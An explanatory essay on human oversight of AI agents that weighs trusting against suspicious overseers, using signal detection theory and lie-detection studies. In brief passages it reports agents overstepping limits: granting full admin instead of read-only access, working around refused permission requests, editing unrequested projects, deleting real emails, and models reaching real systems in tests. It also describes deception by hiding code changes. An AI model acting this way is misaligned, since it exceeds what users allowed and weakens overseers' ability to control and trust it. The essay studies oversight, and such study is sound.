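# Should human overseers of AI systems be habitually trusting or habitually suspicious?

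## Trust, suspicion and the overseer's job

Human oversight of an AI system means that people check what the system does and have the power to stop or correct it. People oversaw machines before AI, but the work changed with AI agents, programs that take a goal in ordinary language and choose their own steps towards it. An agent may edit files, run commands, send email or spend money. It can do any of these badly, and it can do things that nobody asked for, so someone is usually in a position to intervene before its choices take effect. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu note in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) that the EU AI Act requires humans to retain meaningful control over high-risk AI.

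An overseer is anyone who approves, reviews, rates or audits an AI system's work. Some overseers habitually take others at their word until they have a reason not to, and some habitually look for hidden problems. A wary overseer seems better able to guard against a deceptive system, but one who stops everything seems to make the system worthless. Whether either claim holds depends on what overseers do and on what "trust" and "suspicion" mean, which varies a good deal between the fields that have studied them.

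### What overseers do

In the most familiar arrangement, a person approves an AI system's actions one at a time. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally worked this way by default, waiting for the user's consent before running a command or modifying a file (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*). In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated reviewer the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, though users can still choose to approve actions themselves (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about approval requests and then surveyed 115 more. Among the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. These answers are self-reported,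 so the true share of careful readers is probably lower.

Other overseers let the agent finish and then review the work. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers, who talked about this kind of review more than any other form of oversight and rarely watched an agent while it ran. They put much of their effort in beforehand, listing things the agent must never delete or drafting a plan with it. Review is slow because the developers did not write the code, and they must check all the work again after every correction in case the agent changed something unrelated while fixing the fault.

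Unlike approvers, human raters say which of a model's outputs they prefer, and developers use those judgements to train the model. The research agenda in *Cognitive Science*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots among the things that can cause systematic errors in ratings. While an approver who wrongly allows a bad action lets that one action happen, a rater who keeps rewarding a certain kind of bad output helps teach the model to produce it.

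Finally, auditors review records after the fact. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The company reviewed more than 141,000 items, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Auditing can also happen while a system is in use. UK AISI expects automated filters to flag suspicious activity and a human to confirm the finding before anyone takes a costly step. That person may not know the code and may face a stream of cases, nearly all of them fine.

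A habit of trust or suspicion that suits one oversight job could easily be wrong for another. An approver can prevent harm, while an auditor of old records can only discover it. But an approver who hesitates also holds up the work in a way that an auditor does not.

### Deception, misalignment and plain error

Overseers look for bad actions, and actions can be bad for different reasons. An agent deceives its overseer when it creates a false belief in the overseer that helps the agent continue what it is doing. In case studies on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic gives the example of an agent hiding a code change.

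Misalignment is a broader category, in which the agent pursues something other than what its user intended and may do so openly. In one incident from Anthropic's announcement of the new default, someone at the company asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account. Nothing in the description suggests that Claude concealed this. Plain error, in which the agent attempts the right task but gets it wrong, is even more ordinary. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues gave the example of an agent writing code that mentions classes missing from the codebase.

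These labels describe the reason for an action, but the overseer sees only the action. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues about refusing several requests from the coding agent Codex during a debugging session. The agent eventually stopped asking and continued another way. The practitioner felt that it had worked around the refusals, but could not tell whether it had stayed within the limits, because an agent looking for a permitted alternative would behave the same way. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent changed other projects too, which its permissions allowed.

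The difference matters because suspicion involves thinking about motives. Asking why an agent might want a change to go unnoticed could well lead an overseer to a hidden change. That question is little help when an agent refers to a class that does not exist, an error the overseer can find by looking up the class. Routine inspection is also less likely to catch deceptive work, since a competent deceiver will fit the work to the inspection it expects.

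### Trust, reliance and suspicion

The standard account of trust in machines comes from *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of depending on the agent's output. The review links the two using a model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often don't allow it, as when an operator trusts an automated controller but leaves it off because there is no time to engage it.

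People can also rely heavily on an AI system without necessarily trusting it. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that when they have three hours to deliver, they read nothing, test the result and ship it.

In 1995, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman proposed an equally influential definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party whether or not one can monitor them. *Trust Us*, a paper on appropriate trust in AI, reconciles the two definitions by proposing that people weigh the attitude against the risk they perceive, which determines how willing they are to be vulnerable. A workable definition that draws on both is that trusting an agent means being willing to be vulnerable to it because one expects it to act well.

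Trustworthiness is a property of the agent. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, distinguish a system's actual trustworthiness from the trustworthiness people perceive in it, and either can be present without the other. The match between people's trust and what the system deserves is called calibration. They also distinguish trust in a system's performance from trust in its morality, since a system can be both highly capable and deceptive. This second distinction is more useful to an overseer, because months of correct code are good evidence of an agent's competence but rather weak evidence of what it would do if misleading its overseer served some purpose.

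Some philosophers reply that people can only rely on a machine, as they rely on a chair, because trust requires a trustee with good will or a sense of obligation. Everett and colleagues answer that people nonetheless treat AI systems as things they can trust. Participants in one study found it natural to say that they trust an AI and odd to say that they trust the moon. This doesn't settle what trust is, but overseers' attitudes matter whatever they are called. In a cross-cultural study in the same review, people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones but changed their own judgements about as much in response to either, so a questionnaire about trust is a poor guide to what somebody will approve.

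Suspicion is more than a low level of trust. Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield (2014), in *The Construct of State-Level Suspicion*, reviewed work from several disciplines and concluded that suspicion consists of three things occurring together: uncertainty, extra mental effort such as searching for alternative explanations, and a perception that someone may intend harm. Without the uncertainty, suspicion becomes distrust, a settled expectation that the other agent will act badly. In their analysis, trust inhibits suspicion, while distrust can trigger it.

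The Suspicion Propensity Index, a questionnaire built on this work, illustrates the difference. It describes eleven everyday situations and asks people how well various reactions fit them. Calhoun, Bobko and colleagues (2017) reproduce it in *Suspicion, Trust, and Automation Final Report*. In one situation, a shop attendant hands over what looks like too little change. A trusting customer does not count it, while a suspicious customer wonders whether the mistake was deliberate or how it happened. The remaining reaction, which the index scores as paranoia, is to be certain that the attendant is cheating "like all cashiers" and to count the money in front of him.

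That last customer is also a fair example of cynicism, which is distrust of a whole class before any evidence about the individual. The cynic counts the change, but checking alone does not reveal the attitude behind it.

Lee and See's use of "distrust" can cause confusion, because it covers any trust that falls short of what a system can do. An overseer who thinks well of an excellent system, but not quite well enough, would count as distrusting it, even without expecting bad conduct or having reached a fixed judgment about it.

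### Disposition, state and policy

The same cautious behaviour can come from a disposition that is stable across situations, a temporary state, or a rule. The index just described is meant to measure the first. On the second, Calhoun and colleagues report preliminary findings from an experiment with about 370 people in which suspicion rose, levelled off and then declined. The experimenter had expected the decline, reasoning that suspicion takes effort that people cannot keep up for long. If that holds for overseers, even those with a suspicious disposition will not stay suspicious all day.

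How often overseers refuse also depends heavily on the task. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Plans may give people more to disagree with, so the gap does not measure vigilance. It does show that an overseer's refusal rate cannot be treated as a trait of the overseer.

A policy is a rule that the overseer follows regardless of how they feel. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how well people without a software background use such policies. All 113 participants supervised the same simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved each action separately, another left the decisions to an automated reviewer, and a third wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for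 spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

The rule-writers blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved each action, and 14.5 points less than the group with the automated reviewer. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in their group, 133 did so because a participant approved them on the spot. An "ask" rule doesn't work as a policy, because it leaves each decision to the person's disposition and their state at that moment. An instruction to the agent isn't a policy either. Yan recalls a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting" and then watched it delete messages from her real inbox.

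An overseer can expect good conduct and still check everything. One developer in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues reads and approves every line because colleagues make decisions that depend on this developer knowing exactly how the code works, not because of any concern about bad intentions. On a strict reading of the 1995 definition, this developer does not trust the agent, because inspecting everything is a way of declining to be vulnerable, but on Lee and See's definition the developer may trust it a great deal. Lee and See's definition seems better here, since a favourable expectation can survive any amount of inspection and will matter when inspection is impossible. A practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed said, "I trust the tool, but that doesn't mean it does what it claims to". Watchfulness can even grow along with reliance. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises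 as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users let Claude Code work for longer without approving each step, yet interrupt it more often.

An overseer who expects bad conduct and rejects the work unread is suspicious in the everyday sense, but has no doubts and isn't looking for anything. They will stop every deceptive action they are shown, along with every honest one, without telling any of them apart. This is useless as a disposition, but it can be quite sensible as a policy for a narrow class of actions. For example, 56.1% of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues would never grant an agent full administrative rights over a machine, and someone can hold to that rule while thinking well of the agent.

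The everyday labels "trusting" and "suspicious" describe neither kind of overseer well, because each combines what a person expects, how hard they look, and how much evidence they need before they object. Research on detection distinguishes between sensitivity, which is the ability to tell bad cases from good ones, and the criterion, which is the readiness to flag a case as bad. A habit of trust or suspicion might change one without changing the other.

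### Four questions in one

In practice, whether overseers should be habitually trusting or suspicious is a question for their employer, who has four decisions to make. One is whom to select, which depends on stable differences between people and on the other traits that accompany them. Calhoun and colleagues report that among more than 500 students who took an early version of the Suspicion Propensity Index, those with higher scores tended to have more paranoia, neuroticism and negative emotion. An employer who hired for suspicion might get those as well.

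Even if suspicious people make good overseers, training people already hired to be suspicious may not work, or may not bring the same benefit. Training can also give overseers knowledge without trying to change their attitudes. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that it helped to know what the agent gets wrong and what it gets right almost every time.

Another option is to brief overseers before a session, which affects their current state of trust or suspicion. Experimenters do this routinely. In a study of 261 students who picked routes for a military convoy with the help of an automated adviser, Calhoun and colleagues used training slides to warn participants that enemy agents might have hacked the adviser, so that they would keep the possibility of malice in mind. Such a warning takes little effort to give, but its effect may fade along with the suspicion it creates.

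The last decision is what procedure to give overseers, including which actions need approval, who looks at what, and which requests to refuse without discussion. The drawbacks are easiest to see here. A practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that an agent "defeats the point of being faster" if it needs a click every ten seconds. Standing rules cut the average number of prompts in Yan's experiment from 18 to 10.9, but they did not reliably save time once the time spent writing them was included.

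An overseer is useful only while their false alarms (good actions that they flag) and the delay they cause stay tolerable. How much is tolerable depends on the stakes, and a hospital or a bank can accept more of both than someone building a prototype. Beyond that point, safety suffers as well as convenience, because people switch the checks off. By Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission requests altogether. Anthropic published that figure while arguing for its own automated reviewer, so it had a reason to emphasize the failings of manual approval, but the figure fits what practitioners told Salerno and colleagues about clicking through prompts or skipping them.

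## Detecting better versus flagging more

An overseer can catch more bad actions by flagging more actions of every kind, without getting any better at telling bad actions from good ones. Signal detection theory lets researchers measure sensitivity (how well the overseer tells the two apart) separately from the criterion (how readily the overseer flags an action). Engineers developed the theory for electronic signals in the 1950s, and psychologists later applied it to perception, memory and medical diagnosis. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using it to study how people detect inaccurate and unfair AI outputs.

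### Two curves and a threshold

Suppose an overseer scores each action by how bad it looks. Good actions mostly score low, but a few look alarming, such as a legitimate command that deletes old backups. Bad actions mostly score higher, but some look routine. A graph of how often each score occurs would show two overlapping bell-shaped curves, with good actions on the left and bad actions on the right. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) uses the example of glaucoma, an eye disease that usually comes with high pressure in the eye. In its illustration, a reading between 10 and 40 could come from a healthy eye or a diseased one, so even a perfectly consistent doctor will make mistakes.

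The overseer still has to decide, and the simplest consistent method is to choose a score, called the threshold, and flag every action that scores above it. Flagging a bad action is a hit, and passing it is a miss. Flagging a good action is a false alarm, and passing it is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of bad actions flagged, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good actions flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) points out that, with the same evidence, nobody can reduce misses without accepting more false alarms.

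Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely a curve spreads. Researchers cannot observe the curves directly, but they can estimate the distance from the two rates if they assume that both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 16% into about −1. An overseer who flags 84% of bad actions and 16% of good ones has a d′ of about 2. One who flags 84% of both has a d′ of 0, which is no better than flagging actions at random.

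The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves:

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

When c is zero, the threshold is halfway. A positive c means the overseer wants more evidence before objecting, as a trusting person might, and a negative c means they object readily. Researchers use different conventions, so the same sign can mean opposite things in different studies. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), for example, the thing to detect is correct advice, so a negative c describes someone who tends to accept what the AI recommends.

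Swets and colleagues apply these ideas to mammography. A radiologist who orders further tests whenever the chance of cancer reaches 5% might find 80% of cancers and wrongly alarm 20% of healthy women. With a threshold of 2%, the radiologist might find 95% of cancers and wrongly alarm 50% of healthy women. By the formula above, d′ hardly changes, going from about 1.7 to about 1.6.

They contrast this with a study of six general radiologists, who read 118 cases unaided and again months later with a checklist of visual features and a computed probability of cancer. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, their hit rate rose from 67% to 80%, raising d′ from about 1.3 to 1.7. The radiologists could instead have kept the old hit rate and cut false alarms from 20% to 8%. Better evidence made either improvement possible, which a change of threshold alone could not have done.

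### Ten thousand actions

Harmful actions are likely to be much rarer in an overseer's work than cancers in a referral clinic. Suppose an overseer sees 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and has a d′ of 1.5. The distribution of good actions peaks at 0 and that of harmful ones at 1.5.

A trusting overseer might set the threshold at 2.0. About 31% of the harmful curve and 2.3% of the good curve lie above that point, so this overseer catches about 3 of the 10 harmful actions and wrongly flags 227 of the 9,990 good ones. A suspicious overseer with the same d′ might set the threshold at 1.0, catching about 7 and wrongly flagging 1,585. The lower threshold adds roughly 350 false alarms for each additional harmful action caught.

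A third overseer keeps the trusting threshold of 2.0 but has a d′ of 2.5. This person also catches about 7 harmful actions, with only 227 false alarms.

| Overseer | d′ | Threshold | Harmful actions caught (of 10) | Good actions flagged (of 9,990) | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 227 | 1.3% |
| Suspicious | 1.5 | 1.0 | 6.9 | 1,585 | 0.4% |
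| More sensitive | 2.5 | 2.0 | 6.9 | 227 | 3.0% |

The share of flags that are correct (hits divided by all flags) is low for all three overseers, because good actions outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1 and even a small false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. Even the most sensitive overseer's flags are wrong about 97% of the time. At this base rate, a flag is a reason to look again but very weak grounds for an accusation.

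The share of flags that are correct also depends heavily on the base rate. If half of the 10,000 actions were harmful, 93% of the trusting overseer's flags and 81% of the suspicious overseer's would be correct, with no change in either person's d′ or threshold. An experiment that shows people equal numbers of lies and truths can therefore make a judge's accusations look far more reliable than they would be at work.

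Overall accuracy is no better a guide. The trusting overseer judges about 97.7% of the 10,000 actions correctly and the suspicious one about 84.1%, but someone who flags nothing is correct on about 99.9%. Deception researchers similarly use the Park–Levine formula to predict a judge's accuracy from the proportion of messages that are lies. Judges with different habits can also be equally accurate. *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory* (Lynn and Barrett, 2014) reports that a judge with a d′ of 2 can be right about 80% of the time with a c of either −0.5 or 0.5. It also describes an experiment in which 67 people earned points for recognising angry faces and lost a relatively large number for missing one. The people who were readier to call a face angry were right less often but earned more points.

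Accuracy can also fall without any loss of ability. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI models use customer reviews to judge whether restaurant recommendations met a user's requirements. Half of the recommendations were wrong. The researchers varied the accompanying account of how an assistant had supposedly checked its work. The models wrongly rejected 39% of the correct recommendations when given no account and 60% when given a detailed one, and they caught at least 99% of the errors in both cases.

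With the account, accuracy dropped from 80% to 70%, but sensitivity (d′) did not fall, going from 2.42 to 2.66. The response criterion (c) moved from −0.94 to −1.59, so the models had become more suspicious without becoming worse at telling the cases apart. The rise in false alarms is a firmer result than the d′ estimates, which are somewhat fragile because they depend on z-scores that change very fast as a rate approaches 100%. The rise varied by model, with one model's false-alarm rate going from 58% with no account to 96% with the most elaborate one, while two Claude Opus models changed little.

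### Where the threshold should go

The best threshold for flagging an action depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose an overseer looks at an action and thinks it has a probability p of being harmful. Passing it has an expected loss of p times the loss from a miss. Flagging it has an expected loss of (1 − p) times the loss from a false alarm. Flagging is better when the odds that the action is harmful, p to (1 − p), exceed the loss from a false alarm divided by the loss from a miss. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the overseer should flag any action whose odds of harm are above 1 to 100.

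Those odds depend on how common harmful actions are and on how this one looks. The likelihood ratio captures the second part. It is the height of the harmful curve at a given score divided by the height of the good curve there, so a ratio of 10 means that the score is ten times as probable for a harmful action as for a good one. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, multiplies this ratio by the odds before looking. The overseer should therefore flag an action when its likelihood ratio exceeds

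β = (odds that a case is good) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

Swets and colleagues give a fuller version that also includes the benefits of correct decisions. The simpler version works if the loss assigned to each mistake includes the benefit the overseer would have gained by deciding correctly.

For two bell curves of equal width, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio at a score x is d′x − d′²/2. Setting that equal to ln β, the natural logarithm of β, and solving for x gives

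best threshold = d′/2 + (ln β)/d′

The term d′/2 is the midpoint between the curves, so (ln β)/d′ is the best value of c.

In the example, the odds that an action is good are 999 to 1. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, β is almost exactly 1 and the best threshold is about 0.75. An overseer at that threshold would catch nearly 8 harmful actions and wrongly flag about 2,260 good ones. If a miss is only as bad as 100 false alarms, β is about 10 and the best threshold is about 2.28. The overseer would then catch about 2 harmful actions and wrongly flag about 110 good ones.

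If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 100, the trusting overseer's mistakes do about 920 units of harm and the suspicious overseer's about 1,890. Having no overseer would result in 1,000, so the suspicious one is worse than none. If a miss does 1,000 units of harm, the totals are about 4,670 for the suspicious overseer, 7,140 for the trusting one and 10,000 for no overseer. The right degree of suspicion therefore depends on the stakes, but a fixed habit doesn't adjust to them. An agent may tidy a document and then alter a payroll within the same hour, and a single threshold is unlikely to suit both. The overseer with a d′ of 2.5 does better than the other two at either level of stakes (about 540 and 3,310), without changing the threshold.

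Chen and colleagues make a similar calculation for their AI judges. The extra suspicion would be worthwhile only if a missed error were about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. That figure assumes half of the recommendations are wrong. If one in 1,000 were wrong, the same change in the miss and false-alarm rates would be worthwhile only if a miss were about 15,000 times as harmful as a false alarm.

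The best threshold also depends on the overseer's ability. Lynn and Barrett show that when the consequences of errors or the base rates favour one answer, people who discriminate poorly should lean further towards that answer than people who discriminate well. They compare this to walking more slowly through a cluttered room in the dark. For an overseer with a d′ of 1, when a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the best threshold in the example is 2.8. At that threshold, they would catch only about one harmful action in 28, which is too few for meaningful oversight. An overseer who looks too trusting may therefore be responding sensibly to weak evidence, and improving the evidence would be the better remedy.

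People don't find the best threshold easily. Lynn and Barrett cite research in which people adapted better to base rates than to how harmful each kind of error was. This is worrying for oversight, because harmful actions are rare, which favours a high threshold, but missing one may do great harm, which favours a low one. Overseers who respond to the rarity and neglect the harm will be too trusting. Lynn and colleagues add that people bring expectations to such tasks, which bias them in ways that neither the base rate nor the harm from errors justifies. A disposition to trust or to suspect could well have this effect.

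### What a disposition would have to change

Anyone who recommends that overseers be habitually trusting or suspicious has to show that the disposition either raises d′, their ability to tell good behavior from bad, or moves their threshold for flagging closer to the best one for the job. Evidence that suspicious people catch more lies shows neither unless it also reports how often they mistake true statements for lies.

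Suspicion could plausibly raise d′, because a suspicious person searches for more evidence. If the overseer in the example found a second clue as informative as the first and independent of it, d′ would rise from 1.5 to about 2.1. Reaching 2.5 would take nearly three such clues in total. But a person can also become warier without learning more about the action, in which case only the threshold for flagging it changes.

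The case for trust can also rest on d′. Carter and Weber (2010), in *Not Pollyannas*, showed 29 people eight simulated job interviews, four of which contained lies. People with higher generalized trust, meaning a higher default estimate of how trustworthy others are, had higher d′, and trust accounted for 24% of the variation in d′. Trust had no significant relationship with the criterion, c. This is the right kind of evidence for the claim, but there is little of it. With only four liars, a participant's hit rate can take just five values, so each person's d′ is a rough estimate. Carter and Weber also acknowledge that the study was poorly suited to measuring c, because participants knew they would see eight videos. The lack of a significant relationship with c is therefore weak evidence that trusting people were no slower to accuse.

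Deciding where the threshold should be requires knowing how often bad actions occur in the job and how serious each kind of mistake is there, which laboratory studies seldom show. An employer who wants more flags can also get them without hiring suspicious people, by asking for them or by writing a rule that sends certain actions to a second reviewer. An employer can't raise d′ just by asking, so a disposition that improved d′ would be worth more than one that only moved the threshold.

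However, d′ depends on the available evidence as well as on the overseer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, distinguishes whether the relevant cues are available in time from whether the person can notice them. If a log omits a command that an agent ran, neither a trusting nor a suspicious reader can judge that command. The AI judges in the restaurant experiment faced a milder version of this problem, because the reviews were not labeled with the restaurant they described. When Chen and colleagues added that label, the false-alarm rate of the most suspicious model fell from 96% to 65% under the most elaborate account. Hit rates stayed above 94% in every condition. Chen and colleagues treat the improvement as a shift in criterion, but better evidence would also produce fewer false alarms with hardly any lost hits.

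### Where the model is too simple

The formulas assume the two curves are equally wide, but in oversight they probably are not. Bad actions range from crude deletions that anyone would notice to changes disguised as good work. Suppose the harmful curve in the example were twice as wide as the good one, with its peak still at 1.5. The usual formula would then give a d′ of 1.75 for an overseer with a threshold of 2.0, and 1.25 for one with a threshold of 1.0. The trusting overseer would appear to detect better, though both saw exactly the same evidence. Researchers who rely on one hit rate and one false-alarm rate per person could therefore mistake a difference in threshold for a difference in skill. To avoid this, Swets and colleagues describe having judges rate their confidence in each case, which lets researchers calculate both rates at several thresholds and compare the results across all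 of them.

Another difficulty is deciding how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions* (Herzog, 2016) observes that decision makers in health care are often unable or reluctant to say how they weigh one mistake against the other, and may not know. An employer could start from the threshold that overseers already use and work out the ratio it implies. In the example, a threshold of 2.0 is best if a miss is about 150 times as bad as a false alarm, and a threshold of 1.0 is best if it is about 690 times as bad. A manager who cannot name the right ratio may still be able to say that one of these is absurd.

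An overseer who is unsure how bad a miss would be should be more suspicious than a simple compromise between thresholds would suggest, because the worse possibility dominates the average. Suppose a miss is equally likely to be 100 or 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. On average it is 550 times as bad, and the best threshold is about 1.15. The midpoint between the best thresholds for the two possibilities is about 1.52, which would flag fewer cases.

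The example also assumes that there are ten harmful actions regardless of who is overseeing. In practice, that number may depend on the overseer. A lenient rater can teach a model to produce more bad work, and an agent may react to refusals by finding another route. Game theorists model such situations as inspection games, in which each side's best choice depends on what the other does. Counting the harmful actions caught will understate the value of a low threshold if it deters such actions, and will make oversight look more effective than it is if the threshold drives them out of the overseer's sight.

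## The case for trusting people as lie detectors

More trusting judges had a higher d′, which contradicts the common belief that suspicious people are better at detecting lies. Before running their interview experiment, Carter and Weber asked 46 MBA students to imagine a company with a run of dishonest job applicants and to choose one of two equally experienced managers to interview the next ones. Sue assumes that everyone she meets is basically trustworthy, while Colleen assumes that people will try to get away with anything they can. Thirty-nine students chose Colleen. They mostly said that trusting people are gullible, and some thought trusting people were less intelligent.

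Carter and Weber took the vote to mean that people expect more suspicious people to be better at detecting lies. But the scenario gave students the goal of keeping applicants from fooling the interviewer, and did not mention honest applicants whom Colleen might turn away. A student who thought Colleen was just quicker to accuse people of lying, and no better at detecting lies, could also reasonably have chosen her.

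The belief that suspicious people are cleverer also appears elsewhere. In *Trust and Social Intelligence*, Yamagishi (2011) describes asking hundreds of Japanese students about two proverbs, one saying to regard everyone as a thief and the other saying that you will never meet a devil. About 66% thought that people who believe the first are smarter. Stavrova and Ehlebracht (2019) call this belief *The Cynical Genius Illusion* because cynical people tend to do worse on tests of ability.

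Doubts that trusting people are gullible go back at least to a 1980 review by the psychologist Julian Rotter. According to *General trust and judgments of trustworthiness* (Kosugi and Yamagishi, 1998), the research Rotter reviewed did not clearly support the idea that trusting people easily believe whatever others say. A person can believe strangers by default but stop when evidence against them appears, whereas a gullible person keeps believing them. However, Carter and Weber point out that the questionnaires of that period were mostly unreliable, which would have made a real link with gullibility harder to find. Even if trusting people are no more gullible than others, they aren't necessarily better at detecting lies.

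### How trust might teach detection

Toshio Yamagishi, a social psychologist, developed the main argument for that stronger claim. It starts from the cost of caution. Someone who deals only with old friends and long-standing partners rarely gets cheated, but also misses better offers from strangers. A trusting person accepts some of those offers. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Trusting people enter more dealings in which somebody could cheat them.
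2. These dealings teach them the signs of bad faith.
3. They can recognise those signs in people they have never met.
4. Therefore, trusting people are better at detecting deception.

Suspicious people protect themselves by avoiding dealings in which they might be cheated, so they have less opportunity to learn to tell who is lying. Carter and Weber add that people learn more from some mistakes than from others. Someone who trusts a cheat usually suffers for it and remembers, but someone who disbelieves an honest person may never find out. Carter and Weber therefore predicted that trusting people would be better at recognising liars but no better at recognising honest people.

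Skill at reading people could also be the cause of trust rather than its result. People who read others well can trust strangers with less risk, because they will probably notice a cheat in time, while those who read others badly are safer assuming the worst. If so, making someone more trusting would only expose them to more cheats.

Carter and Weber could not tell which account was right and thought both might be. They note that putting people in a trusting mood just before a test should not help on either account, because the skill either takes years to acquire or was there already. An employer could therefore look for trusting people when selecting skilled overseers, but could not create the skill by encouraging trust in a briefing.

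Some other factor, such as intelligence, might make people both more trusting and better at detecting lies. Sturgis, Read and Allum (2010), in *Does Intelligence Foster Generalized Trust?*, found that more intelligent people tend to be more trusting. But Law, Jackson and colleagues (2018), in *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*, note that earlier studies found little or no relationship between intelligence and lie detection ability.

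### Reactions to good and bad news

In two experiments, Kosugi and Yamagishi asked participants to estimate how likely a character in a story was to act in a trustworthy way. Without further information about the character, trusting participants gave higher estimates than suspicious ones. When the story included something bad about the character, trusting participants lowered their estimates more than suspicious ones did.

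This is good evidence that trusting people don't ignore warning signs, but weaker evidence that they are more sensitive to them, because their trust started higher and had further to fall. Suppose one reader starts out 70% sure that a character will behave well and another starts at 50%. Both then learn something that is ten times as probable about an untrustworthy person as about a trustworthy one. By Bayes' rule, the first reader should drop to about 19% and the second to about 9%. The trusting reader's estimate falls by 51 percentage points and the other's by 41, even though both gave the evidence the same weight.

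The same arithmetic predicts that suspicious people will react more strongly to good news. If the evidence pointed just as strongly the other way, the first reader would rise 26 points, from 70% to 96%, and the second would rise 41 points, from 50% to 91%.

Hayashi and Yosano (2005), in *Trust as an adaptive strategy*, found this kind of symmetry. After a survey led them to conclude that Kosugi and Yamagishi's trust scale was unsuitable for studying how people respond to information about others, they used a different measure in two experiments and a postal survey. Suspicious people responded strongly to favourable information and quickly became inclined to trust the person it described. Hayashi and Yosano interpret both sides of the symmetry as strategies that give people more opportunities to deal with others. A simpler explanation is that people learn from evidence in much the same way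 but start with different expectations.

Another limitation of the stories is that fictional characters have no real intentions, so nobody can say whether the trusting readers' estimates were more accurate. The stories also gave readers the incriminating information, while someone trying to detect a lie usually has to find such information.

### Predicting who will cooperate

When people play a game with real choices, a guess about what a player will do can be checked against what that player did. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Yamagishi concluded that trusting people judge character accurately. Hayashi and Yosano (2005), in *Trust and Belief about Others*, trace that conclusion to an experiment of this kind by Kikuchi, Watanabe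 and Yamagishi.

Accuracy in such a game can be misleading, because trusting people tend to predict cooperation and so can score higher when most players cooperate, even if they know nothing about the players. If 60% of players cooperate, someone who predicts cooperation at random 80% of the time will be right 56% of the time, while someone who predicts it at random 40% of the time will be right 48% of the time.

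Yamagishi and Kosugi (1999) ran three experiments with classmates who had known each other for a few months. Overall, the students did no better than chance at telling who had cooperated and who had defected. Trusting students were more accurate when the game was anonymous, while socially anxious students were more accurate when the players knew each other's identity. People's choices may reflect their character when they are anonymous and their concern for reputation when they are identified, so different people might be good at predicting each. But these advantages could also be luck, since each appeared in only some conditions and the students as a whole did not beat chance.

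The best support from these games comes from Hashimoto, Maeda and colleagues (2020), in *The Association Between the Level of General Trust and the Judgment Accuracy*. In the study, 107 female first-year undergraduates judged whether members of their group would cooperate in a similar game. More trusting students were more accurate, both about people who cooperated and about people who did not. A habit of predicting cooperation would have improved only their judgements of people who cooperated, so the more trusting students do seem to have been better at telling the two groups apart. However, the study tested how well they predicted behaviour in a game, which is different from noticing that someone is lying.

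### Eight job interviews

To test lie detection, Carter and Weber recorded second-year MBA students in interviews for a real job. Half the students had to answer truthfully, and half had to tell at least three substantial lies that would make them look like better candidates. Each student received $20, and could earn another $20 if the interviewer believed them. The students wrongly thought the interviewer was an expert in lie detection. Of the 16 interviews, Carter and Weber kept four honest and four dishonest ones, preferring dishonest interviews with more and bigger lies.

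The 29 judges had rated statements such as "Most people are basically honest" in a questionnaire several days earlier. More trusting judges tended to have a higher d′ and to catch more liars (r = 0.54). Trust was only weakly correlated with the number of honest candidates a judge recognised (r = 0.12), and that correlation was not statistically significant. This fits the prediction that people learn more from trusting a cheat than from doubting an honest person. Suspicious judges were about as confident as trusting ones despite catching fewer liars.

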